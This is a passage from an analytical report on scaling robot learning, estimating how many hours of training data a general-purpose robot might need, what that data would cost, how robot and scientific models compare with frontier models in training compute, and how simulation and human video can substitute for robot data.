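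Zhao's point is hard to dispute, although the strict scoring understates the robot's skill. If each toy were an independent attempt, finishing 40% of rooms with about 14 toys would mean putting away roughly 94% of toys. Sunday reports successfully folding 778 of 785 garments. At that rate, its robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. Figure's rate for four towels was 62%, but the two companies used different items and settings.

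Under Ensslen's definition, any failure in a new home counts as a failure to generalise, even if the robot would have failed just as often in a familiar one. Pretraining raised success nearly sevenfold in homes that neither policy had seen, so some of what was learned did transfer. Figure also reports that Helix 2.5 roughly matched its predecessor, which had trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5's own success rate in familiar homes is missing. If it were also near 56%, most of the failures would come from the difficulty of the chores, not from the new surroundings. The 30 homes may also be easier than average, since the article's writer thought they looked like well-lit show homes.

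### What outsiders can check

Every large curve in this section comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result. Generalist offers GEN-1 to selected partners, NVIDIA sells the chips that train such models, and Xiaomi has its own robotics business. Investors value Figure at $39 billion, and the company has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing power, which is easier to justify if its curve continues. Figure's critics also have a commercial interest, because they have rival products.

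Xiaomi's results are the easiest to check, because Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), links to the code and the trained model. Figure published its counts and scoring rules, and also posted about four hours of video, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Outsiders can use this material to look for obvious errors, but they cannot repeat the test without the robot and the model. GEN-0's robot results are harder to assess because they lack trial counts, and Pei notes that readers cannot reconstruct such information from headline scores.

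Success rates are lower on public benchmarks than on the tasks companies choose themselves. Xiaomi's model set a record on RoboDojo, a simulation benchmark with 42 tasks, by succeeding in 13.9% of attempts, up from the previous best of 8.8%. Its success rate was 18.8% on tasks that test precision and 3.6% on those with open-ended instructions. In Xiaomi's own household tests, its success rate was 75%. Simulation may put a model trained on real recordings at a disadvantage, but the gap shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of tasks.

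Forecasters can therefore rely on the curves only for a fairly narrow claim: as suitable data grows by one or two orders of magnitude, prediction error falls and success on the tested tasks rises. The curves don't establish general reliability. GEN-1 reached 99% on selected tasks, but only after its developers changed much more than the amount of data, and the best results in unfamiliar homes still leave between a quarter and a half of attempts unfinished.

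## How much data would a general-purpose robot need?

Estimates based on published figures range from about 150,000 to almost two billion hours of recordings. Several companies already own more than the low estimate, and the high estimate equals over 200,000 years of continuous recording. Both extrapolate from the same two measurements of robot performance but assume different curves. Of two other approaches, one starts from the size of a language model's training set and the other from how fast companies are collecting data.

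### Matching a language model

In It Can Think, the roboticist Chris Paxton set the target at 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Paxton counts one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second:

2 trillion tokens ÷ 10 per second = 200 billion seconds ≈ 6,340 years

That is 56 million hours. (Paxton's own total, 6,377 years, contains a small slip.) No robot records something useful every second, so Paxton multiplied by ten and rounded up to 70,000 robot-years. The final step divides the work among 1,000 robots and assumes tenfold help from simulation and another tenfold from human video:

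70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

Paxton thinks such a fleet would be a billion-dollar project, and invites readers to quibble with the "made-up math". The last two divisions are the most questionable. One year of robot data plus ten years of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years of data, but Paxton divides by 100. That assumes simulation and video multiply each other's value, which Paxton admits may be false. If they only add up, the project takes 3.3 years.

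| Assumption changed | Paxton's value | New value | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7 years |
| Size of training set | 2 trillion tokens | 20 trillion | 7 years |
| Useful tokens per second | 10 | 23 | 0.3 years |
| Useful tokens per second | 10 | 3,000 | Under a day |
| Share of time that yields useful data | About 1/11 | 1/5 | 0.3 years |
| Robots | 1,000 | 100 | 7 years |
| Help from simulation | 10-fold | 100-fold | 26 days |
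| Simulation and video together | 100-fold | 21-fold | 3.3 years |
| Simulation and video together | 100-fold | None | 70 years |

The token rate has the widest range because a token is an arbitrary unit for a robot. *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes a model that encodes up to 1.33 seconds of movement for two arms and a torso, with at most five tokens for position and five for rotation for each of the three. Using all 30 tokens over the full 1.33 seconds gives about 23 tokens a second, so Paxton's figure of ten is reasonable if only movements count. The 3,000 in the table instead counts 300 tokens for every image. The model trained on about 407 billion tokens, a fifth of Paxton's target, and many of them came from images and text.

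Paxton may have allowed too much or too little for idle time. Unidata's *Robot Arm Training*, a vendor's guide, reports 5 to 5.5 usable hours per operator per working day, about a fifth of a 24-hour day, but this figure is for egocentric video, not robots. Each of Paxton's robots would have to record about 800 useful hours a year. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September 2026, which is at most 200 hours per robot in total.

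The calculation is good evidence that a rich company could build a dataset as large as Llama 2's, but it doesn't show whether a robot needs that many tokens or whether that many would be enough.

### Extending the growth of datasets

Physical Intelligence described the data behind π0, its 2024 model, as the largest robot interaction dataset to date. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) puts it at just over 10,000 hours. By April 2026 the dataset behind Generalist's *GEN-1* had passed 500,000 hours, or 57 years. The record had therefore grown fiftyfold in about a year and a half, doubling roughly every three months. Goldberg's 100,000 years is still far off:

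100,000 years ÷ 57 years ≈ 1,750 ≈ 2^10.8

Those 10.8 doublings would take about three years at the recent pace, and eleven if data double once a year.

Generalist's data growth looks more linear than exponential. The company had 270,000 hours in November 2025, and adding 10,000 a week would have brought it to about 490,000 by April 2026. At that rate, it would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. The industry's total grows faster when new companies start collecting. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026) reports that Build AI, which films factory workers, went from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to a million in April 2026. According to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026), NVIDIA also has a million hours of human demonstrations and has released a tenth of them.

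The Chinese retailer JD has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026, it set out to collect 10 million hours of data within two years from up to 600,000 people, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). If JD succeeds, the largest dataset will have grown tenfold in two years. At that pace, it would reach 100,000 years of data in early 2032.

All these projections combine different kinds of data. π0 was trained on data from robots, while GEN-1's pretraining data came entirely from people wearing recording devices. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used 100,000 hours from handheld grippers but only 7,200 from the company's own robots, less than π0's total two years earlier. Scale AI, a data supplier, told Davison that it had gathered over 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year, so robot data are growing too, but more slowly than the headline totals. The amount of data to project from is also unclear. In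 August 2026, 量子位 cited an estimate of 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data worldwide, no more than Generalist alone reported having.

### The bill for 880 million hours

A hundred thousand years of continuous recording is about 880 million hours. In *具身数采隐性账本高昂*, 喻 (2026) reports Chinese prices from November 2026 and says that processing egocentric video costs about as much as filming it. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) puts preparation much higher, at 500 to 700 yuan an hour for footage that costs about 100 yuan to film. Dollar amounts below assume seven yuan to the dollar.

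| Kind of data | Price per hour | Bill for 880 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 yuan | $63–126 billion |
| Robot-free demonstrations | 100–200 yuan | $13–25 billion |
| Egocentric video, basic processing | 80–100 yuan | $10–13 billion |
| Egocentric video, costly preparation | 600–800 yuan | $75–101 billion |

Processing affects the cost of video as much as the choice of camera does, since thoroughly prepared video can cost as much as teleoperation. Buyers and sellers may also count hours of data differently. Yi (易), a contributor to one crowdsourcing platform, recorded about half an hour of chores such as wiping tables, but the platform accepted just over 20 minutes.

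The lower cost estimates are large but not absurd. 易 cites a forecast from the broker 浙商证券 that the market for robot data will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174 billion in 2030. At today's prices for data collected without robots, buying 880 million hours would take 42 to 84 years of spending at the 2026 level, or six months to a year at the 2030 level. The forecast assumes that demand will rise sharply, so it isn't independent evidence that anyone will pay.

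Labour might be harder to find than money. At Unidata's rate and 250 working days a year, the recordings would take about 670,000 people a full year. Under JD's plan, each participant would contribute an average of only 17 hours.

Training would also add to the cost of collecting the data. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told 喻 of an industry rule of thumb that the computing for training costs 10 to 20 times as much as the usable data. For the cheapest dataset in the table, that would add at least $100 billion. Testing is also slow. Li's team helped evaluate 100 tasks, with 20 attempts per task, which took dozens of people and about a hundred robots two months, working in two shifts.

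### Extending the performance curve

A more direct method starts from what robots have achieved with a known amount of data. In the EgoScale experiments, Zheng and colleagues measured an average completion score of 0.30 after pretraining on 1,000 hours of egocentric video and 0.71 after 20,000. Many curves pass through two points. If the score follows a log-linear trend, the working is:

- Gain per tenfold increase in data: (0.71 − 0.30) ÷ log₁₀(20) = 0.315
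- Tenfold increases needed to reach 0.99: (0.99 − 0.71) ÷ 0.315 = 0.89
- Data needed: 20,000 × 10^0.89 ≈ 155,000 hours

If the remaining error, which is 1 minus the score, follows a power law instead, the same two points give:

- Exponent: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.29) ÷ ln(20) = 0.294
- Data needed: 20,000 × (0.29 ÷ 0.01)^(1/0.294) ≈ 1.9 billion hours

The second answer is about 12,000 times the first, although the curves stay within about five points of each other between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. Xiaomi's success rates also lead to very different answers. If both curves are fitted to its results at 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the log-linear trend reaches 99% success at about 190,000 hours and the power law at about 800 million. Xiaomi measured 69% at 10,000 hours, but the two fits predict 68% and 69% there, which are too close together for the measurement to distinguish them.

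Small measurement errors also greatly change the power-law estimate. Each EgoScale average rests on about a hundred attempts, so it could easily be off by five points. If the score at 20,000 hours had been 0.76, the power law would require about 150 million hours, compared with 45 billion if it had been 0.66.

Near 99%, the power law is the better guide. The log-linear trend would pass a perfect score at about 166,000 hours, so it has to flatten before then, and failure rates followed power laws in the simulations of *The Curse of Precision*. Newer results don't settle which curve is right. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found that success on four tasks rose with every increase in egocentric data up to 7,831 hours, with robot data and training steps held fixed, but that range is too short to show which curve fits better. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 trained on over 400,000 hours of egocentric video, which,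 according to 易, raised its average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. EgoScale's log-linear trend would have reached a perfect score with far less data. The tasks and models differ, so this is not a direct test, but it is a reason for caution in applying a curve from five tasks to a wider set.

Neither answer describes a general-purpose robot. The score includes partial credit, and the robot also learned from 20 to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of the five tasks. A household robot would face thousands of tasks, many without a demonstration. On the other hand, GEN-1 reached 99% on selected tasks with a tiny fraction of 1.9 billion hours, helped by changes other than more data. The power-law figure is best read as an estimate of the hours needed if nothing changes except the amount of data.

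### Touch, precision and different hands

Some skills may need information that most of the new recordings lack. 易 describes a garment worker who wears a head camera while sewing. She feels whether the cloth is aligned and adjusts her grip, but the camera doesn't record the pressure of her fingers. O’Shei notes that NVIDIA's recordings add hand and head tracking to the video but lack touch and joint forces. Datasets that include touch are much smaller. Davison describes one, RH20T, which records force, sound and touch in about 110,000 robot sequences across some 150 tasks. If sewing or plugging in cables depends on such signals, another million hours of ordinary video may help little.

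Precision raises the data requirement further, especially when objects vary. In *The Curse of Precision*, the limit on peg clearance was 2.35 millimetres when objects varied in position, orientation and size, and 1.00 millimetre when only their positions varied. A factory can reduce this variation by holding parts in fixtures, but a general-purpose robot has to handle varied objects and tight fits together.

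Data can also lose value when the hardware changes. *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model* points out that every new generation of robot makes older teleoperation data less useful, and most companies are still changing their designs. If each type of hand needed its own dataset, the estimates above would apply to each design separately. The evidence so far suggests that some training can carry over between hands. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model to predict the joint movements of a hand with 22 moving joints, and the pretraining also helped on a robot with a simpler three-fingered hand once the model had trained on some practice data from that robot. But when they pretrained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

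### Variety, practice and working fleets

The best evidence for a much lower requirement is *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026). They recorded only 23 hours of people using a handheld gripper, but in 424 environments. The resulting policies picked up unfamiliar objects in new places in 83% of attempts, opened unfamiliar doors and drawers in 81% and closed them in 96%. On one type of arm, their picking policy succeeded in 81% of attempts, against 25% for a version of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's much larger general model.

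At about eight hours per skill, 10,000 skills would take under 80,000 hours. This estimate is probably too low, because picking, opening and closing are among the simplest skills, and a person or another AI model first showed the robot where to make contact. The success rates of 80% to 96% are also well short of 99%. Still, the result makes it doubtful that basic skills would require hundreds of millions of hours, provided that the recordings come from enough different places.

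Companies that collect data have little incentive to provide that variety. Li told 喻 that collection teams prefer to film as many saleable hours as possible in one location, because moving costs money, while the teams that train models want new tasks and surroundings. *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (财新网, 2026) reports that many vision-language-action models still lack sufficiently varied training data. Consistent technique also helps. At Ant Group's robotics company, a robot learned to hesitate from operators who hesitated while picking up parcels. The company told 喻 that the model learned the task after the company's fastest operator recorded a few hundred new examples.

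A robot's own practice can replace some demonstrations. Generalist reports that GEN-1, which also learns from its own attempts, folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. In some tests it matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. Some of these gains came from better pretraining rather than practice.

Robots at work are the largest potential source of data. Pertsch told Davison that the cost of robot data will fall rapidly once robots earn money while collecting it. A robot that works eight hours a day for 300 days records 2,400 hours a year. At that rate, 1,000 robots would need about 370 years to record 880 million hours, 100,000 robots would need less than four years, and a million would need between four and five months.

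Because of this feedback loop, any forecast based on today's collection rates could greatly underestimate how fast data will accumulate. But customers will buy 100,000 robots only if the robots are already useful, and a fleet that does one job in similar warehouses will mostly record the same movements. The loop therefore helps most after developers have a product reliable enough to sell and versatile enough to work in many places. Until then, they have to pay for varied data themselves.

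## Why do robotics and science models use so much less training compute?

Scarce data also limit how much computing power developers can usefully apply to training. According to Epoch AI, the largest manipulation models in August 2025 typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier AI models in other fields. If the data shortage eased, developers might be able to use far more compute quickly, and robots might improve suddenly. Whether that could happen depends on what the 1% includes and on how large a model a robot can use.

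### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI's researchers gathered robot models from public lists, experts' suggestions and their own database, and kept those whose developers had tested them on a real manipulation task. They could estimate training compute for 26, of which 14 were among the five largest when released. They fitted one trend to those 14 and another to frontier models chosen in the same way. On 6 August 2025, the frontier trend was at about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the robot trend at about 2.3 × 10^24, a ratio of 96, which Epoch AI rounds to 100.

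Both trends grow four- to fivefold a year, so robot models were about three years behind and not catching up. The ratio at the start of 2018 was about 44. The 90% interval for the robot trend in August 2025 runs from 5.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gap could easily be several times larger or smaller.

| System | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt (Google) | June 2018 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
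| Rubik's cube robot (OpenAI) | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| GR00T-N1.5 (NVIDIA) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, adapted to robot control | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
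| *For comparison:* Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

PaLM-SayCan, which has the most training compute in the robot data, is three years older than the comparison. It used PaLM, one of the biggest language models of 2022, to choose which skill to perform next, while separate and much smaller policies moved the arm. Epoch AI treats it as an outlier. No later robot model in the data matches its training compute, and by August 2025 the fitted trend had risen above all of those later models.

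### How much of the compute is borrowed

PaLM-SayCan ranks so high because of Epoch AI's counting rule. If a model's parameters affect what the robot does, Epoch counts all the compute ever used to train them. The figure for RT-2 therefore includes the training compute for PaLI-X, the vision-language model RT-2 was built on, and for the two older models Google used to build PaLI-X.

Training on robot tasks alone uses much less compute. Epoch AI could separate this compute from the total for ten of the 26 models, and GR00T-N1.5 had the most, at about 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly a sixth of the model's own total and one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Even this run relied partly on synthetic and simulated data.

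The rule leaves out compute used to run simulations or generate training data. NVIDIA's Cosmos world models supplied some of the data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly twenty times GR00T-N1's total. Epoch AI applies the same rule to language models, but has since warned that synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, can use significant compute that official counts often miss.

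The researchers also left out models whose compute they could not estimate to within a factor of about 30. One was Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on Gemini 2.0. Epoch AI estimates that training the older Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Gemini 2.0 took as much and that compute is counted toward Gemini Robotics, the gap in August 2025 was closer to 14-fold than 100-fold.

However, the compute used to pretrain a robot's vision-language model may do little to improve its physical skill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that modest vision-language models already identify objects and interpret commands well enough, so a better one doesn't usually produce better movement. π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters and Helix one with 7 billion. A developer could close most of Epoch AI's compute gap by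 attaching a frontier language model to a robot that still handles objects poorly.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Two 2026 papers give enough detail for rough updates. *LAP* (2026) describes a robot policy with 3 billion parameters, trained for about 50 hours on 64 Google TPU v6e chips. Google rates each chip at 918 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the run used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, not counting any pretrained model it started from. Small research groups can therefore still publish competitive robot work with a tiny fraction of frontier compute.

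*Cosmos 3* (2026), from NVIDIA, is at the other extreme. Its largest released world model has 64 billion parameters and started from Qwen3-VL 32B, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba trained the underlying Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the inherited compute alone is:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

NVIDIA's engineers measured their training speed at 673 trillion operations a second on each of 2,048 chips, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day altogether. A month at that rate would bring the total to about 10^25 FLOP. But the version NVIDIA released as a robot policy is smaller. It started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which contributes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the same arithmetic.

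Frontier training compute is also lower than the 2025 trend implied. Extending Epoch AI's line to December 2026 gives nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published that month by Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the wording does not rule out higher compute for Anthropic's strongest models, and he uses a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them.

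A frontier figure of 10^26 FLOP is only about 10 times the training compute of the largest Cosmos 3 model and about 60 times the compute that Cosmos 3's robot policy inherited. Nesov's guess is about 30 and 180 times those amounts. The gap has narrowed mostly because the borrowed model is larger and the frontier figure is lower, so the narrowing is poor evidence that robot training itself has caught up.

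Comparing single training runs also understates the difference in resources. Epoch AI found that final runs used less than half of research compute at all three companies it compared, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A robotics company that matched the compute of one Claude training run would still need far more to match the experiments behind it.

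### Proteins, materials and weather

Training compute varies even more among scientific models. The developers of two large biological models have published either their total training compute or the numbers needed to calculate it with the six-times rule. For AlphaFold and the weather models, the estimates below are the chips' rated speed multiplied by the training time, assuming 40% utilisation.

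| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | DNA sequences | 2 × 10^24 | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 1.07 × 10^24 | Developers' figure |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei, 2023) | Past weather | Up to 5 × 10^22 | Four models, each 16 days on 192 chips |
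| GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Past weather | 9 × 10^21 | Four weeks on 32 chips |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2021) | Solved structures and related sequences | 3 × 10^21 | About 11 days on 64 chips |
| UMA (Meta, 2025) | Calculated properties of molecules and materials | Roughly 10^21 | Half a billion structures, 50 million active parameters |

The UMA figure could be wrong by a factor of ten because it includes only a rough correction to the six-times rule. The rule ignores the fact that networks like UMA reuse their parameters for each pair of neighbouring atoms.

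In robotics and science, training compute closely follows the supply of data. DNA and protein sequences are plentiful, and models trained on them come within about a factor of 100 of the 2025 frontier trend in compute. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather, and nobody can take more measurements of past conditions. It used about 25,000 times less compute than the frontier trend.

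In chemistry and materials, much of the computing happens before training starts. One of UMA's training sets, OMol25, took about six billion processor core-hours of quantum-mechanical calculation. Assuming each core performs ten billion useful operations a second, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than training UMA took. Comparisons of training runs omit this work, as well as laboratory measurements, which require equipment and staff time. A smaller training run also doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. AlphaFold 2 transformed protein structure prediction with about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

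### How much compute the data can support

The rule of thumb for training compute makes the limit on robots explicit:

C = 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens seen in training. Take 500,000 hours of recordings, about the size of GEN-1's pretraining data, and a model with 10 billion parameters. The recordings last 1.8 billion seconds. One pass over them takes:

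- At 10 tokens a second: 6 × 10 billion × 18 billion ≈ 10^21 FLOP
- At 1,000 tokens a second: 6 × 10 billion × 1.8 trillion ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The lower rate roughly counts movements, and the higher one includes camera images. The compute estimate from the higher rate happens to match the largest robot-specific run that Epoch AI found. Successive frames are so alike that including the images takes a hundred times the compute but provides much less than a hundred times the information. Repeated passes over the data also raise training compute without adding new examples.

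A larger model can use more compute on the same data. Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter, a ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found close to the best use of a fixed compute budget. If the ratio held for robots, N would equal D/20, and the formula would become:

C = 0.3D²

Ten times more data would then justify a model ten times larger, which would take a hundred times more compute to train. So a hundredfold gap in compute could come from only a tenfold shortage of data. That gap looks easier to close, but only if developers can use the larger model. The next table shows how many hours of recordings it would take to use 10^26 FLOP in one pass over the data. It covers two models, one at Chinchilla's ratio, which has about 900 billion parameters, and one with 14 billion, a typical upper size for robot models in 2026.

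| Tokens a second | 900 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 million hours | 330 million hours |
| 10 | 510 million hours | 33 billion hours |

JD's planned 10 million hours would exceed the smallest of these figures but fall far short of the others. Chinchilla's ratio comes from text, and the best ratio for robot data may be quite different.

### Would more compute produce a jump?

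Epoch AI describes the gap as a possible compute overhang, meaning computing power that is available but cannot yet be used well. Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger models, so lack of access to compute is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to scarce data, based on conversations with robotics experts and public commentary. Xiaomi's finding that more data helped more than a larger model supports this explanation.

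The richest developers could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed, the run would cost about $140 million, or 4% of Figure's initial $3.5 billion commitment to computing power.

Training compute for robotics would jump only if the missing data became available suddenly. If datasets instead grow tenfold every two years, C = 0.3D² implies that useful compute grows tenfold a year, and robotics models would take several years to catch up with the frontier.

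A frontier model could bring a more sudden change. In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay, ameliakmichael suggests that it might direct smaller robot policies, build much more accurate simulations or recover the missing actions from existing video. Success at any of these could provide a large amount of training data within months. But ameliakmichael also notes that coding agents have not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which may mean that collecting more real-world data is unavoidable.

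Even then, the benefit of a hundredfold increase in compute is hard to predict, because published robot scaling curves mostly show the effect of adding data, not compute.

The robot's own hardware is a separate obstacle. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) explains that language-model developers can train a model first and then find the chips to run it, but robot makers usually have to start with the chip. Most frontier robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA's best robot computer, Jetson Thor, has about a tenth of the computing power of its B200 data-centre chip. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together, needs two data-centre chips, with roughly the power of 20 Thors, to update about seven times a second.

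Robots can't just use a bigger chip, because it would need too much power. A data-centre chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, more than a humanoid's whole body uses in normal motion, and the robot's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, the chip would drain the battery in over an hour, not in minutes as they say, but that is still too short for a working shift. The robot also couldn't carry the cooling equipment. In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that smooth humanoid movement needs substantially more computing power, memory bandwidth and energy efficiency than current systems provide.

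Robot makers have two ways around the size limit. They can train a large model and distil it into a small one, so the robot's chip limits the final model but not the compute used to produce it. Or they can run the model on a nearby server. In tests, Chiam and colleagues used one B300 chip to serve seven robots running DreamZero without missing a deadline, but they assumed a network delay of only 10 milliseconds and used a shortcut without checking how it affected the robots' work. The seven robots fully occupied the chip, so a model ten times larger would probably need more than one chip per robot.

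The small market for onboard robot chips slows their improvement. NVIDIA earns higher margins on data-centre chips, which now compete with its Jetson Thor robot chips for the same advanced manufacturing lines, so it has little reason to prioritise robot chips until their sales grow. Manufacturing capacity is not yet a serious limit, since Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million robot chips in 2030 would need only about 10,000 silicon wafers. Because onboard chips improve slowly, a sudden improvement from larger models would probably reach factories and warehouses with their own servers before homes with unreliable connections.

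## Can video, simulation, world models or language models replace robot data?

Developers have four main ways to avoid collecting robot data: training robots in simulation, learning from video of people, planning with a world model, and having a general-purpose language model control the robot. All four have produced robots that do something useful with few or no demonstrations of the task. But a robot that needs no demonstrations of a new task may still depend on thousands of hours of robot data from earlier in its training.

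### Simulation

Simulation has largely replaced robot data for walking. Practically every company making humanoids teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to Understanding AI. Figure had a digital copy of its Figure 02 robot try to walk millions of times, which simulated years of practice in a few hours. The physical robot could walk once Figure installed the resulting policy. Skild, which develops general-purpose robot models, trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years that could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

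The main weakness of simulation is the gap between simulated and real physics. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes it with two equations:

x_sim(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e)

x_real(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, u is the action, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each part. The same action in the same state can lead to different results in the simulator and in the real world because f_sim only approximates f_real.

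For walking, developers get around this by varying the simulation settings so that the policy must learn to walk on thousands of different terrains. In one method from Stanford's course slides (2026), a teacher policy first learns with full knowledge of the simulated terrain, friction and disturbances. A student policy then learns to imitate it using only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. On a real slope, those readings contain enough information about the ground for the student to adapt.

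Manipulation is harder because contact is difficult to simulate. The simulated robot that learned to hammer a nail in 2017 held the hammer in a way that probably wouldn't work in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction poorly. The best recent result comes from the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 environments. A model trained on this data completed several tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers limited the work to rigid and hinged objects, and left open the problems of inserting parts and handling cloth, rope, food and liquids.

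Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that simulation will nevertheless make robots reliable. Language models first learned by imitating text, then became much more reliable through reinforcement learning. Robot policies that learn by imitation also have reliability problems, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Vedder proposes rebuilding real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, letting the policy practise there, and then returning it to the real robot.

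Rebuilding real scenes in simulation looks most promising for tasks that simulators already handle well, though this is a prediction, not an experimental result. A faithful copy of a kitchen gives the policy the right layout and objects, but the policy still practises with simulated friction. Rebuilding the scenes is becoming easier. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Lingxiao Guo gave recordings of a real robot to GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, and Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene, estimated its physical properties and built a working copy in the simulator MuJoCo.

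### Video of people

Video of people doesn't include motor commands, and *EgoWAM* (2026) describes two main ways to make up for this. Developers can convert the person's hand movements into robot movements, or they can track how the objects moved and work out how a robot could move them in the same way.

The most detailed open test of the first approach comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*. They assembled 50,000 hours of egocentric video, about four-fifths of it from the internet, with estimates of how the hands moved in three dimensions. For each hand they recorded the position and orientation of the wrist, and converted the distance d between the thumb and index fingertip into how far a robot's gripper should open:

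g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

The two reference distances are for a closed and an open hand, so g runs from 0 to 1. Sixteen numbers describe both hands at each moment, and they can also describe a two-armed robot with grippers. Ma and colleagues started with 104,000 hours of footage and kept less than half, removing footage in which the hands were out of view, the estimated movements jumped, or little was happening.

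They then pretrained models on different amounts of this video and gave each model 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 tabletop tasks. The demonstrations and tests took place in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulation benchmark.

| Human video | Familiar scenes | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87–89% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
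| 5,000 hours | 87–89% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Human video made almost no difference in familiar scenes but helped greatly in new ones. Each tenfold increase in video added about nine percentage points to the success rate on new backgrounds and eight when everything varied. If those trends continued, reaching 99% success on new backgrounds would take about 40 million hours of video, and reaching it when everything varied would take hundreds of billions. Other improvements were more effective than adding video would be. A later version reached 68.9% in the hardest condition with the same 50,000 hours, helped by extra wrist cameras and longer training on the robot demonstrations.

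Human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. In tests of a simpler model on new backgrounds, 5 demonstrations per task after 5,000 hours of video worked better than 50 demonstrations without video. The saving was smaller in familiar scenes, where 10 demonstrations after 5,000 hours of video gave 50.1% success, compared with 69.5% for 50 demonstrations without video.

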